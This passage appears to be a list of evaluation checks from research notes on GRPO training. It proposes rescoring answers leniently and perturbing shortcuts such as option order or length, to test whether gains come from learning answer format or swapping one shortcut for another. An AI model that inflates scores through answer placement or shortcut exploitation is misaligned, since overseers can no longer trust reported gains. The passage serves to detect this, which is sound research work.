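- Count missing and unreadable answers, and score the responses again with a program or a person that accepts any clear answer. If the gain disappears, the model has mainly learned to put its answers in the right place.
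- Choose several untargeted shortcuts before training, such as the order or length of the answer options, and change each one while keeping the question the same. Do this with the trained model's own responses, and include a shortcut that works quite differently from the targeted one. If the model relies more on any of them than the GRPO baseline does, the training has at least partly replaced one shortcut with another. If it relies on them just as much, the benefit stops at the shortcut that the bias model learned.
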